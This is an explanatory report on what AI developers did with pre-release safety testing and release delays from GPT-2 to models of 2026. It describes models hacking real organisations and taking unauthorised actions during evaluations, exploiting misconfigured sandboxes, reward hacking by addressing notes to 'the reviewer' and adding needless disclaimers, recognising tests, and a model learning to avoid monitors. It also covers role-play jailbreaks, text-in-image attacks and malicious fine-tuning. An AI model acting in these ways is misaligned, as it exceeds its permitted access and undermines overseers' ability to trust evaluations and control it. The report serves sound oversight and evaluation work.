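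Claude Opus 4.5 is a better-documented example. While preparing to release Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested it in a new way, by having it use ordinary programs on a computer screen. Opus 4.6 gave harmful help that it gave much less often, or not at all, in text-only conversations. Researchers then ran the same test on Opus 4.5, which customers had been using for weeks, and got similar results. Four more weeks of testing before Opus 4.5's release might well have missed this weakness unless someone had used the time to build the new test.

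Several of the most serious discoveries of 2026 concerned what models had done during testing. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives a chronology. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and determined that Claude had hacked three organisations. In September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test of its hacking abilities. Google's staff may have known earlier. In OpenAI's case, the victim, Hugging Face, noticed the intrusion first, about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

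These cases are poor arguments for longer testing on its own. The tests had already produced the dangerous behaviour, and the companies either failed to see it in time or did not report it promptly. Another month of the same tests, with the same gaps in monitoring, would have given the models more opportunities to attack somebody. Extra time would have helped if staff had spent it reading the records and closing the routes from the test computers to the internet.

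Better tools can also find problems that earlier testing missed. In the weeks after Opus 4.6 was released, Anthropic revised several of the model's scores because an improved detector had found more cases in which it reached an answer by a route the test did not intend. In a test of web research, the detector flagged 11 such answers, which the old detector would not have found however long it ran. After the researchers blocked the leaks that had allowed this and repeated the questions, the model still got eight of them right, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

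### Testing hours and faults found

To measure the value of extra testing time directly, researchers would have to keep the model and the testers the same and count the new faults the testers find each week. Charnock and colleagues cite no such experiment. For automated tests, simple probability gives an idea of how much extra hours can help.

Suppose a model commits a particular fault at random, with probability *p* on each request. The chance that testers see it at least once in *n* independent requests is:

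**P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Anthropic's automated investigation of Opus 4.6's behaviour used around 100,000 requests to the model. The next table shows the chance of seeing a fault with that many requests, and with two and four times as many.

| How often the fault occurs | 100,000 requests | 200,000 requests | 400,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Once in 100,000 | 63% | 86% | 98% |
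| Once in a million | 10% | 18% | 33% |

Extra testing helps most with faults that are between fairly common and very rare. It adds almost nothing for a fairly common fault, because the first batch of tests would already have found it. Testers who do four times the work still have a two-thirds chance of missing a very rare fault. Even a fault that occurs once in a million requests can matter a lot, since a popular model may receive many millions of requests.

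The real chances are lower than those in the table. Anthropic's requests were not independent because they grew out of only about 750 starting instructions, and a model might misbehave only in a situation that none of those instructions covered. Anthropic acknowledges that the tests were certain to miss some very rare failures. More computing power could also provide the extra requests without extra days of testing.

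Anthropic also had AI auditors follow up on their own findings. Twenty auditors investigated Opus 4.6 at once, a model used their findings to propose twenty new directions, and the process repeated. After about fifty rounds, or roughly a thousand investigations, the auditors had clarified several weaknesses but found nothing that broadly contradicted the first results. This suggests that repeating a similar method brings diminishing returns. It might also mean that the auditors shared the same blind spots. Separately, Anthropic had its auditing system examine some models that were dangerously misaligned and others that were merely erratic. The automated scores alone did not always distinguish them, so people had to read the records.

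Bringing in new testers may therefore uncover more faults than giving the same testers more time. Members of the public got past Anthropic's classifiers in about a week, after invited testers had found no universal jailbreak in two months, though the two groups attacked different versions. A test open to outsiders can also be short. Anthropic ran its first live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the faults they find, for one week with Claude Opus 4.8.

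### Limits that more time may not remove

A tester with restricted access can run out of useful work before the testing period ends. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and may allow them to train the model further. With white-box access, they can examine and change all of the model's internal calculations.

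*Frontier AI Auditing* found that outsiders often have only black-box access. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations have not included the developer's live internal systems, so evaluators could hardly judge the safeguards on those systems. Extra weeks do not give testers deeper access to the model or any access to those systems. In the experiment with the planted goal, the one team that failed was the only one without access to the weights or training data.

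Better access can sometimes replace time. If testers can read the probabilities of the model's possible answers, they can estimate how likely a dangerous answer is without sending the same request thousands of times. If they have a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, they can tell more quickly whether the model lacks the ability to help with an attack or just refuses to. Developers have reasons to withhold this access, since an evaluator could leak trade secrets or use it to reconstruct parts of the model, and supervising evaluators takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks, for example by keeping the model on their own servers while outsiders work on it.

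**Worn-out benchmarks** are a different problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and once a model completes nearly all of them, the benchmark can't show how much more the model could do. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, when it had 30 attempts at each. Anthropic concluded that its current tests of cyber abilities could no longer track progress, even though the model had solved only 66% of the tasks in another set, CyberGym, on the first attempt. Staff had also seen abilities that neither set measured.

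Anthropic had similar trouble deciding whether Opus 4.6 could do the work of a junior researcher. It had planned to rule this out if the model scored below certain thresholds, but the model roughly reached them, so the company relied largely on a survey of its own staff. None of the 16 participants thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher, although some thought it might with powerful enough supporting software. Running the old tests for another month would not have settled the question. Testers could use a delay to write harder tasks, but they would do better to start before the model exists.

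**Models that recognise tests** make even a new benchmark less reliable, because they may behave better when they suspect they are being tested. When UK AISI showed Opus 4.6 two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, up from 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. Given a single test conversation, Opus 4.6 identified it as a test 45.5% of the time, while neither earlier model exceeded 15%. Yet it mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2.3% of its interactions with UK AISI, compared with about 11% for the two earlier models, so a tester who counted such remarks might have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking.

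UK AISI found no sabotage of safety research in its tests, but cautioned that a model might misbehave extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it. More time could help testers build more realistic situations, which is presumably part of what Apollo had in mind, but the next model may recognise those as well. Anthropic's researchers tried to address this by suppressing the internal signals that accompany the model's recognition of a test. They concluded that recognising a test may modestly reduce the model's bad behaviour, and that without this recognition it would behave only slightly worse than it did in the tests. An outside tester with black-box access could not run that experiment, however long the test lasted, because it requires access to the model's internals.

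**Testing the wrong version** is the limit a delay could most easily remove, provided the developer stops changing the model. Anthropic found that some snapshots of Opus 4.6 did better on biological and chemical tasks and others on hacking or working independently. To be cautious, it based its assessment of dangerous abilities on the highest score any snapshot achieved. UK AISI tested an early snapshot but later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model. A short check at the end can make an earlier test more useful.

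If engineers keep changing the model during a longer test, the version tested will differ more from the version released. Charnock and colleagues concede that a model may change a lot in 20 working days, leaving testers with thorough results about a version that nobody will release. Freezing the model during the test solves this but delays repairs. On the 42-day calendar, a test of 20 working days would take up the first 28 days. With the last week reserved for release work, engineers would have seven days to repair what the testers found, but one round of fixing, retraining and retesting takes 14.

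## What did developers do with the delays of 2019 to 2025?

Developers took much longer than 42 days to release several earlier models. OpenAI took nine months to publish all of GPT-2 and about seven months to release GPT-4. But a long wait doesn't necessarily mean that the developer postponed a planned release. Of the five cases below, only OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025 had a public release date that the company then postponed for safety tests.

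| Model | Training finished | General release | Earlier release date made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | By February 2019 | In four steps, February to November 2019 | None known |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | March 2023 | None known |
| GPT-4 with vision (OpenAI) | 2022 | September 2023 | None known |
| First Claude (Anthropic) | Early version in 2022 | March 2023 | None known |
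| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Not stated | August 2025 | July 2025 |

### GPT-2: nine months of outside research

GPT-2 can write whole articles by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced the model in February 2019, but the company withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in large quantities. Its examples included fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam.

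The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI published a version with 124 million and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted staged release only in May, when it published a version with 355 million parameters and gave the two largest versions to selected partners. It published the 774-million version in August and the full model in November.

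Much of the research that Solaiman and colleagues describe took place outside OpenAI. By August, the company had four research partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could use it. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the text after someone had trained the model further.

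The Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the machine-written samples, as a propagandist might, so the result doesn't show how convincing GPT-2's text was without human selection. In a later survey, which OpenAI reported in November, people rated the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2. Out of 10, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

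The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on material from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could generate propaganda for each. Detection software often failed to recognise this text but could still give experts reasonable grounds to suspect that it was machine-generated.

OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the text written by the full model, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. In August it had estimated that a practical system might need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. To see why, suppose that 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written, and that a detector catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the human-written ones. It will flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones, so about five in six of its flags will be wrong. If it is right 99.9% of the time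 about both kinds, it will flag about 100 machine-written articles and only about ten human-written ones.

OpenAI published the detector at the same time as the full model, so outsiders could not use it to prepare for the release. But in May it had published text generated by all four sizes of GPT-2, with roughly 250,000 samples for each model and setting. This gave researchers six months to build detectors before the public had the full model, which was probably the clearest benefit of the process to defenders. OpenAI also published a description of the model's biases and a legal agreement that other developers could use to share unreleased models with researchers.

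There is much less evidence that any result altered the schedule. In August, OpenAI wrote that research on credibility made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models, but it published the 774-million-parameter version in the same announcement. It planned to release the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the smaller model changed its mind. In November, new ratings made it "more inclined" to release the full model, which was only slightly more convincing than the one already public. The Middlebury study gave reasons for caution, but OpenAI still released the model.

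Competition seems to have influenced OpenAI at least as much as the research did. When it published the 355-million-parameter version in May, it cited as a reason that many others could already train something similar. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Other organisations released larger language models before November, but OpenAI kept to its plan because it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release. By November, withholding the full model probably protected the public much less than it had in February.

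Some other groups, including Hugging Face and the developers of Grover, a similar model, followed OpenAI in holding back their largest versions. OpenAI describes no safety training of GPT-2 during the nine months, so the delay apparently did not make the model safer, but it did lead to knowledge about the model, some tools and a public discussion.

OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse by November. The danger may have been small from the start, or the first months of restriction may have prevented some harm. Misuse may also have gone unnoticed, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. We can't choose between these explanations without knowing what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

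### GPT-4: seven months of testing and training

GPT-4 is a better test of what a developer can do with a trained model, because OpenAI kept changing it before release. Training ended in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. OpenAI released the model in March 2023.

OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. It wanted to find and repair faults, but it also gave a more unusual reason for taking its time. It worried that the release would make other developers race to build more powerful models and neglect safety, which it called "acceleration risk".

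Some quotations of that sentence give eight months instead of six. The difference may come from what OpenAI counted. August to March covers parts of eight calendar months, although only about seven months passed. According to a footnote to the six-month figure, some safety work started earlier, including tests on versions of the model from before training ended. OpenAI may also have changed the number, because it has revised the system card since 2023. The current version mentions DALL-E 3, an image generator that came out later. Neither figure measures a delay, because OpenAI did not publish an earlier release date.

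More than 50 outside experts, in fields ranging from cybersecurity and chemistry to law, education and healthcare, tested the model over several rounds. OpenAI used their findings to retrain the model and build automatic tests, then had the experts test it again with the new safeguards. Under the 42-day calendar's assumptions, seven months would allow about 14 rounds of repair, but OpenAI does not state how many it completed.

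The experts found problems that ordinary users might have missed. When they researched questions about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours compared with a search engine, though many of its answers were vague or wrong. One expert connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools and had it find a chemical for sale with properties similar to a leukaemia drug's. The drug was a safe choice for the test, but the same procedure might find substitutes for dangerous compounds.

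The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire money and other resources. The versions it tried could not do so effectively. But ARC could not train the model for the task. Despite the seven-month delay, it also never tested the final version, which could handle longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems. ARC itself considered the testing insufficient, according to the Federation of American Scientists' assessment *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up*.

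To repair GPT-4, OpenAI paid people to rank its answers and trained it to prefer the better ones. The company also had GPT-4 grade answers against written rules, rewarding refusals of harmful requests and penalising refusals of harmless ones. To reduce false statements, engineers had GPT-4 find and correct errors in its own answers, then used the corrected answers as training material. They also built new classifiers to detect misuse. OpenAI removed some erotic material from the training data too, but it must have done so before August 2022, so this wasn't work done during the delay.

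| What OpenAI measured | Compared with | Result for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests it should refuse | GPT-3.5 | 82% less often |
| Handling sensitive requests, such as medical questions, according to policy | Not stated, apparently GPT-3.5 | 29% more often |
| Toxic text on a standard set of prompts | GPT-3.5 | 0.73%, down from 6.48% |
| Avoiding false statements on open questions | GPT-3.5 | 19 percentage points better |
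| Avoiding statements unsupported by a supplied text | GPT-3.5 | 29 percentage points better |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions | An earlier version of GPT-4 | About 60%, up from about 30% |

Only the last row compares GPT-4 with an earlier version of itself. The other rows compare it with GPT-3.5, an older and less capable model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in behavior came from the seven months of safety work and how much from GPT-4 being better in general.

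OpenAI also published pairs of answers from an early version and the launch version. The early version gave instructions for making a dangerous chemical at home, while the launch version refused. These examples are closer to a real before-and-after comparison, but OpenAI chose them as illustrations, so they can't show how often the fixes worked. Still, the early version gave help that OpenAI clearly did not want to offer the public, and it needed some months of further training before release. The launch version still had serious weaknesses. Users could sometimes get around its refusals by asking it to play a character that did the opposite of what it normally would.

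Further training made GPT-4 a better product as well as a safer one. In a comparison on more than 5,000 real requests, people preferred its answers to those of GPT-3.5 about 70% of the time. Training that reduces false statements is useful to customers and prevents some harm, so even OpenAI might find it difficult to say how much of the seven months went to safety and how much to product work. OpenAI has not published how many people worked on each.

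ChatGPT also complicates the comparison. OpenAI released it with an older model in November 2022, between GPT-4's initial training and its release. OpenAI then trained GPT-4 further using answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as false, so GPT-4 became safer partly because another model was in public use. If OpenAI had kept both models private, it would have had more time for testing but less information about how people use a chatbot.

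Some members of the public were also using GPT-4 itself before its official release. Microsoft opened a new chat feature in its Bing search engine to a limited group in February 2023, and confirmed in March that it had been running on a version of GPT-4. This preview began about six months into the seven-month interval, so it is hard to regard the whole interval as a period when OpenAI kept the model from the public for safety reasons. In its account of preparing GPT-4 for release, OpenAI does not explain which of its safeguards Bing used, or whether the preview led to changes in the launch version.

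OpenAI considered waiting longer to release GPT-4. It asked forecasters with good records in prediction competitions how different ways of releasing the model would affect acceleration risk. They predicted that waiting another six months, until September 2023, would reduce the risk, as would quieter publicity. OpenAI did not publish the number of forecasters or the size of the predicted effect. It released the model in March 2023 and described its decision as a balance between reducing risk, making the benefits available and learning from use.

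### GPT-4 with vision: a long trial with real users

The version of GPT-4 that can interpret images took longer to release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), its training also ended in 2022, but the company did not make it broadly available until September 2023. The interval was therefore nearly nine months at minimum, and about 13 months if its training ended when the text version's did. OpenAI had explicitly left images out of its March assessment. It has not said whether it planned to release this version sooner.

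OpenAI used the time to give gradually larger groups access to the model. In March 2023, it began working with Be My Eyes, which builds tools for people who are blind or have low vision. Nearly 200 of them tried an app that used the model to describe photographs. By September, the group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. Separately, more than a thousand other people tested the model over three months.

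The first users found errors that mattered in daily life. One reported that the model had confidently described a menu item that didn't exist. OpenAI reduced the number and severity of such errors during the trial, and users noticed that the model got better at reading text in images. Be My Eyes still warned people not to rely on it to read prescriptions, check food for allergens or cross a street.

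Many of the blind users wanted the app to describe people's faces. OpenAI worried that the model would identify strangers or make biased guesses about them. Red-teamers could have found that the model could identify people, but they would have been less likely to discover how much a description of a relative's face meant to someone who couldn't see it. OpenAI learned this from real use while the model was still in limited release, and it began designing safeguards that would let the app describe people without naming them.

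OpenAI also examined a sample of the other testers' requests from July and August. About 20% were general questions about an image, such as "what", "where" or "who is this?", and some of these involved medical conditions or a person's identity. Engineers used the results to revise their tests and safeguards. Meanwhile, outside experts tested the model's knowledge of science and medicine and tried to make it produce hateful or misleading material.

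OpenAI trained the model to refuse most requests to identify a person from a photograph, and it refused more than 98% of them in the company's internal tests. Engineers also turned known attacks on text models into pictures of text and tested whether the model would follow the instructions in the pictures. With an additional system for refusing requests, the model rejected all of these attacks. Early versions had made stereotyped guesses about people in photographs, so OpenAI had the launch version refuse questions that invited such guesses.

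Other faults remained at the end of the interval. The model sometimes misinterpreted a medical image that it interpreted correctly at other times, and OpenAI considered it unfit for any medical use. It usually refused to write about well-known hate groups, but users might get around the refusal by using a lesser-known name or a symbol. OpenAI could have spent many more months on such cases.

This trial is the best-documented example before 2026 of a limited release that helped a developer find and repair faults. Those benefits came from blind users' use of the model rather than from withholding it from everyone else. The delay did prevent a much larger public from encountering the errors before OpenAI had reduced them. But OpenAI published no monthly error rates, so it's impossible to tell whether most of the improvement came in the first few weeks or near the end.

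### The first Claude: a decision with no published work programme

Amodei said on the podcast *WTF Is* that Anthropic also had a chatbot, an early version of Claude, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and chose not to release it (reported in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, 2026). TIME's *Inside Anthropic* places this decision about three months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which would be around late August. NDTV gives March 2023 as Claude's launch date, so Anthropic held Claude back for roughly six or seven months.

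Anthropic delayed Claude for a reason similar to one of OpenAI's reasons for delaying GPT-4. Amodei said he had worried that releasing Claude would start an arms race and leave too little time for safety. A race began anyway after ChatGPT came out. He has called the decision to wait "very commercially expensive". He told TIME he suspected it was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

In March 2023, Anthropic said it had begun deploying Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models was smaller. This supports Amodei's later account that the company had deliberately held the model back. It also suggests that the release depended at least partly on what competitors had already released, not only on whether Claude had passed a particular safety test.

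None of these accounts describes a programme of safety work during the delay. They also omit how many people tested Claude, what faults the testers found, and how the March version differed from the one Anthropic had in the summer. Anthropic's researchers presumably kept working on the model, since that was much of what the company did, but they might have done the same work if customers had been using it.

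This gap in the record matters less for Amodei's stated purpose, which was to avoid a race. A delay can achieve that even if nobody fixes any faults, as long as other developers slow down. By that standard, Anthropic gained at most about three months before the release of ChatGPT started a race. After that, Anthropic could no longer prevent the race by keeping Claude private, although it could still avoid adding to it.

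If Amodei's account is accurate, the developer in this case was willing to give up a commercial advantage. The benefit of the delay depended largely on what another company did next. The case can't show what safety researchers can do with a few extra months.

### gpt-oss: a delay before irreversible publication

On 11 July 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company would postpone an open-weight model it had planned to release the following week. He said OpenAI needed time to run additional safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and did not know how long this would take. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, in two sizes on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

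The gpt-oss models were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Users can retrain an open-weight model to make it more dangerous, so testing only the published version would underestimate the risk. The Middlebury researchers had explored this danger on a small scale in 2019. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could and measured the result, a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

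OpenAI trained the model in two fields. For biology, the company collected tasks related to creating biological threats, gave the model web search, and rewarded it for doing well on them. For cybersecurity, the company trained the model to write and run code in hacking exercises where the player has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. It then compared the altered models with other developers' models and its own.

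The altered versions performed worse than o3, which OpenAI already offered to customers without publishing its weights. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability in both fields, the level at which its safety rules require stronger protections. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but Wallace and colleagues concluded that it did not substantially advance the frontier.

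OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests of the larger model and concluded that it did not reach the High level in either field, even after OpenAI had used its own advanced training methods on it. OpenAI also ran its biology tests on other existing open-weight models. On most of the tests, at least one of those models already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

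It is uncertain **whether the delay made this study possible**. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release the model, but their summary does not date the experiments or mention the delay. The researchers had to collect tasks, build the training environments, train the model and compare it with several others, and the safety group had to review the results. Three weeks would have been very fast for all this, so they probably started before July. OpenAI may have used the added time for the last experiments, the review or other tests that it hasn't described. The evidence shows little more than that the study fits the reason Altman gave.

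If OpenAI did finish the study during the delay, it used the three weeks sensibly, because a bad result could still have stopped an irreversible release. The result was reassuring, so the test's benefit was a better-informed decision. The experiments were designed to measure the model's danger, not to reduce it, and there is no public evidence that the model released in August was safer than the one planned for July.

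The results also show only what OpenAI could do with 2025 methods. Its researchers had expertise and computing power that few attackers can match, which makes the results more reassuring. But attackers can keep trying for years, with better training methods and tools connected to the model. Testing during a delay of three weeks, or even three months, can't cover everything people will learn to do with weights that stay public indefinitely.

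In both 2019 and 2025, OpenAI justified publishing weights partly by how little they added to what was already available. The full GPT-2 wrote only slightly more convincing text than the version before it, and gpt-oss was only slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, if at all. This argument is reasonable for a single release, because withholding a model prevents little harm if people can download something almost as good. But if every developer reasons this way, a series of small steps can lead to a very dangerous model, and nobody can withdraw the earlier ones. A fixed limit is a better safeguard against this, provided the developer keeps to it even when competitors have exceeded it. OpenAI had published no such limit for GPT-2 but had one for gpt-oss, and testing against it was probably more valuable than comparing the model with its rivals.

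## What did developers do with the delays of 2026?

OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025 after its tests suggested that even altered versions of the model stayed below the company's limit for dangerous abilities. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had models that were so good at hacking that the decision to release them was harder. The companies delayed releases, stopped some training, suspended some safety tests and postponed the pretraining of a model.

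| When in 2026 | Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Public access to models of the Mythos class | About two months |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month |
| July and August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| Summer | Anthropic | Cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
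| August | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6 Astra | Probably less than four weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended |
| By 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| By 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new models | Not stated |
| By 30 November | Anthropic | Full internal deployment of one model | Not stated |

Only two of these postponements have a publicly known original date. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November, and Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. For the others, outsiders can't calculate how much time the companies added.

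### Claude Mythos Preview: repairs to the model and the company

Anthropic found a problem with Claude Mythos Preview in February, while the model was still in reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code and answers, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic treated these habits as signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Engineers discarded three days of training, changed the environments that had taught the model these habits, and resumed from a version saved before they appeared.

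This delay was unusually efficient because staff caught the fault early, had a good idea where it came from and lost only three days of training. A single round of repairs on the 42-day calendar takes 14 days and would have started with a finished model, whose unwanted behaviors were probably harder to remove.

In April, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview but decided not to release it to the public. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* attributes the decision to cybersecurity concerns. On 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, said at the time that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

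Anthropic's publicly released models have classifiers that block misuse such as writing malware. Selected partners can use Mythos 5, a related model, without these cyber safeguards. If the classifiers delayed the public release, Anthropic could have shortened the delay by starting on them earlier, since engineers can do most of that work before a model is finished.

The two months also gave defenders a head start, but its value depends on how many weaknesses they repaired. A maintainer who finds 100 weaknesses and repairs 20 still has 80 when attackers get a model of similar ability. Somebody could also steal the maintainer's list of unrepaired weaknesses.

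In early April, during the delay, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to secure the company's own systems. This took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using so many autonomous agents that the old ways of controlling access no longer worked. The company was also adding computer systems quickly, and its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences.

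At Anthropic, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. This is close to what Toner recommends, because the work ended when it met a standard rather than on a fixed date. But Anthropic's post does not list the criteria, so outsiders can't judge how strict they were.

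The engineers cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. They set the computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. They also retired old configurations and improved logging on the company's machines so that staff can see unexpected behaviour as it occurs.

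Most of this probably counts as extra safety work, because the product engineers would otherwise have been building products. But the delay may not have made the work possible, since Anthropic could have moved the same people while selling Mythos Preview to everyone. In its post, the company does not connect the transfers to its decision to withhold the model.

### A month without new training environments

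Another problem at Anthropic in the spring was that staff were producing training environments faster than anyone could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and faults started to outnumber repairs. The company also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained a model on its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers try to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

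In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments it used for production models. The freeze lasted roughly a month. One group of engineers rebuilt the system that runs the environments, while the people who had written the environments tested and repaired their own. Every repaired environment then had to pass a new review before a training run could use it. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including loopholes, broken tasks and wrong settings.

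That figure is one of the few concrete numbers from any delay in 2026, and it is worrying. At that rate, a company with 1,000 environments would have had more than 100 faulty ones in use. The figure doesn't show how many were dangerous, since a broken task may just waste computing power, and the post gives no comparable figure for the months after the freeze. Some faults also survived because reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms or the monitors missed the flawed environments.

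Anthropic suspects that its work on training environments prevented more serious incidents. Its evidence is the experiment in which researchers trained a model in 80 faulty environments. In the same simulated cyberattacks, that model behaved much worse than it had before the training, and much worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

The experiment is good evidence that faulty environments can do a lot of damage. It can't measure what the work in April achieved, because researchers picked all 80 environments for their faults, while most environments in the normal mix had passed the checks. To measure that, they would need to train one model on the March environments and another on the repaired ones, then compare the two.

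### Anthropic's summer pauses

The spring work did not prevent the summer's incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real organisations during evaluations. On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic concluded that its security effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It had monitored some dangerous ones in real time, but for most it only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards.

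Anthropic then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own cyber evaluations. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company said it needed time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

Engineers built a classifier that checks for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it can learn to avoid the monitor and keep the bad behaviour, so the engineers designed a modified version for training to avoid creating that incentive.

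Anthropic staff also searched the records of recent internal evaluations. They found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox software to reach something it was not supposed to. Models had exploited various misconfigured settings, but none of this had led to a break-in outside the sandbox. Anthropic moved its most dangerous internal tests to stronger sandboxes and had unreleased models try to escape from them so that engineers could fix the weak points.

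Some of the other changes took very little time. Anthropic asked outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" in their instructions to models instead of "You do not have internet access". In the July incidents, the models had been told they had no access when they did, which may have led them to treat the real systems they found as part of a simulation. Anthropic also asked testers to check that each task is solvable, because models are more likely to go beyond the permitted targets when they can't solve a task the intended way.

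The pause also hindered safety research, because outside testers could not run cyber evaluations on unreleased models while it lasted. The tests had become dangerous enough to justify stopping them, and the pause gave Anthropic weeks to build sandboxes, but its testers lost some of that time for their own work.

How long all this took is unclear. Gizmodo reported that the post did not specify when outside evaluations would resume. The post now states that they have resumed, so Anthropic may have edited it. It does not give the new classifier's detection rate or the number of paused environments. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning was running again, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier.

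Anthropic dates the transfer of 150 engineers to early April, before the summer pauses and nearly four months before it disclosed the first incidents. Axios reported the transfer together with the pauses, but it was a precaution rather than a reaction like the pauses.

Anthropic was also slow to disclose the pauses. In mid-August, it said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios. Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had stopped some training for several weeks. The statements are compatible, since pausing some training environments is a much smaller step than pausing work on a model. But anyone comparing the two companies in mid-August would have thought that only OpenAI had slowed down.

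### GPT-6 Astra: what OpenAI tested in August

OpenAI paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and it slowed GPT-6 Astra after testing it in August. Astra had no part in the attack, but the two delays overlapped, and OpenAI's new security controls were part of its response to both problems.

Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In early August, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that OpenAI had begun "consciously slowing down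 research to enhance security".

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra |
| 7 August | It announces this and pauses internal work on Astra that does not meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | It discloses the two-week training pause; its largest planned reinforcement learning run is still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
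| 1 September | It classifies Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | It begins to release Astra, starting with selected organisations |

A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had told the government it planned to delay the release, but the planned release date is unknown. OpenAI was still developing Astra on 7 August, so the decision it announced that day probably delayed the release by 27 days at most. The training pause may already have caused some delay before then. The large run that restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so pausing it did not directly improve the model released six days later.

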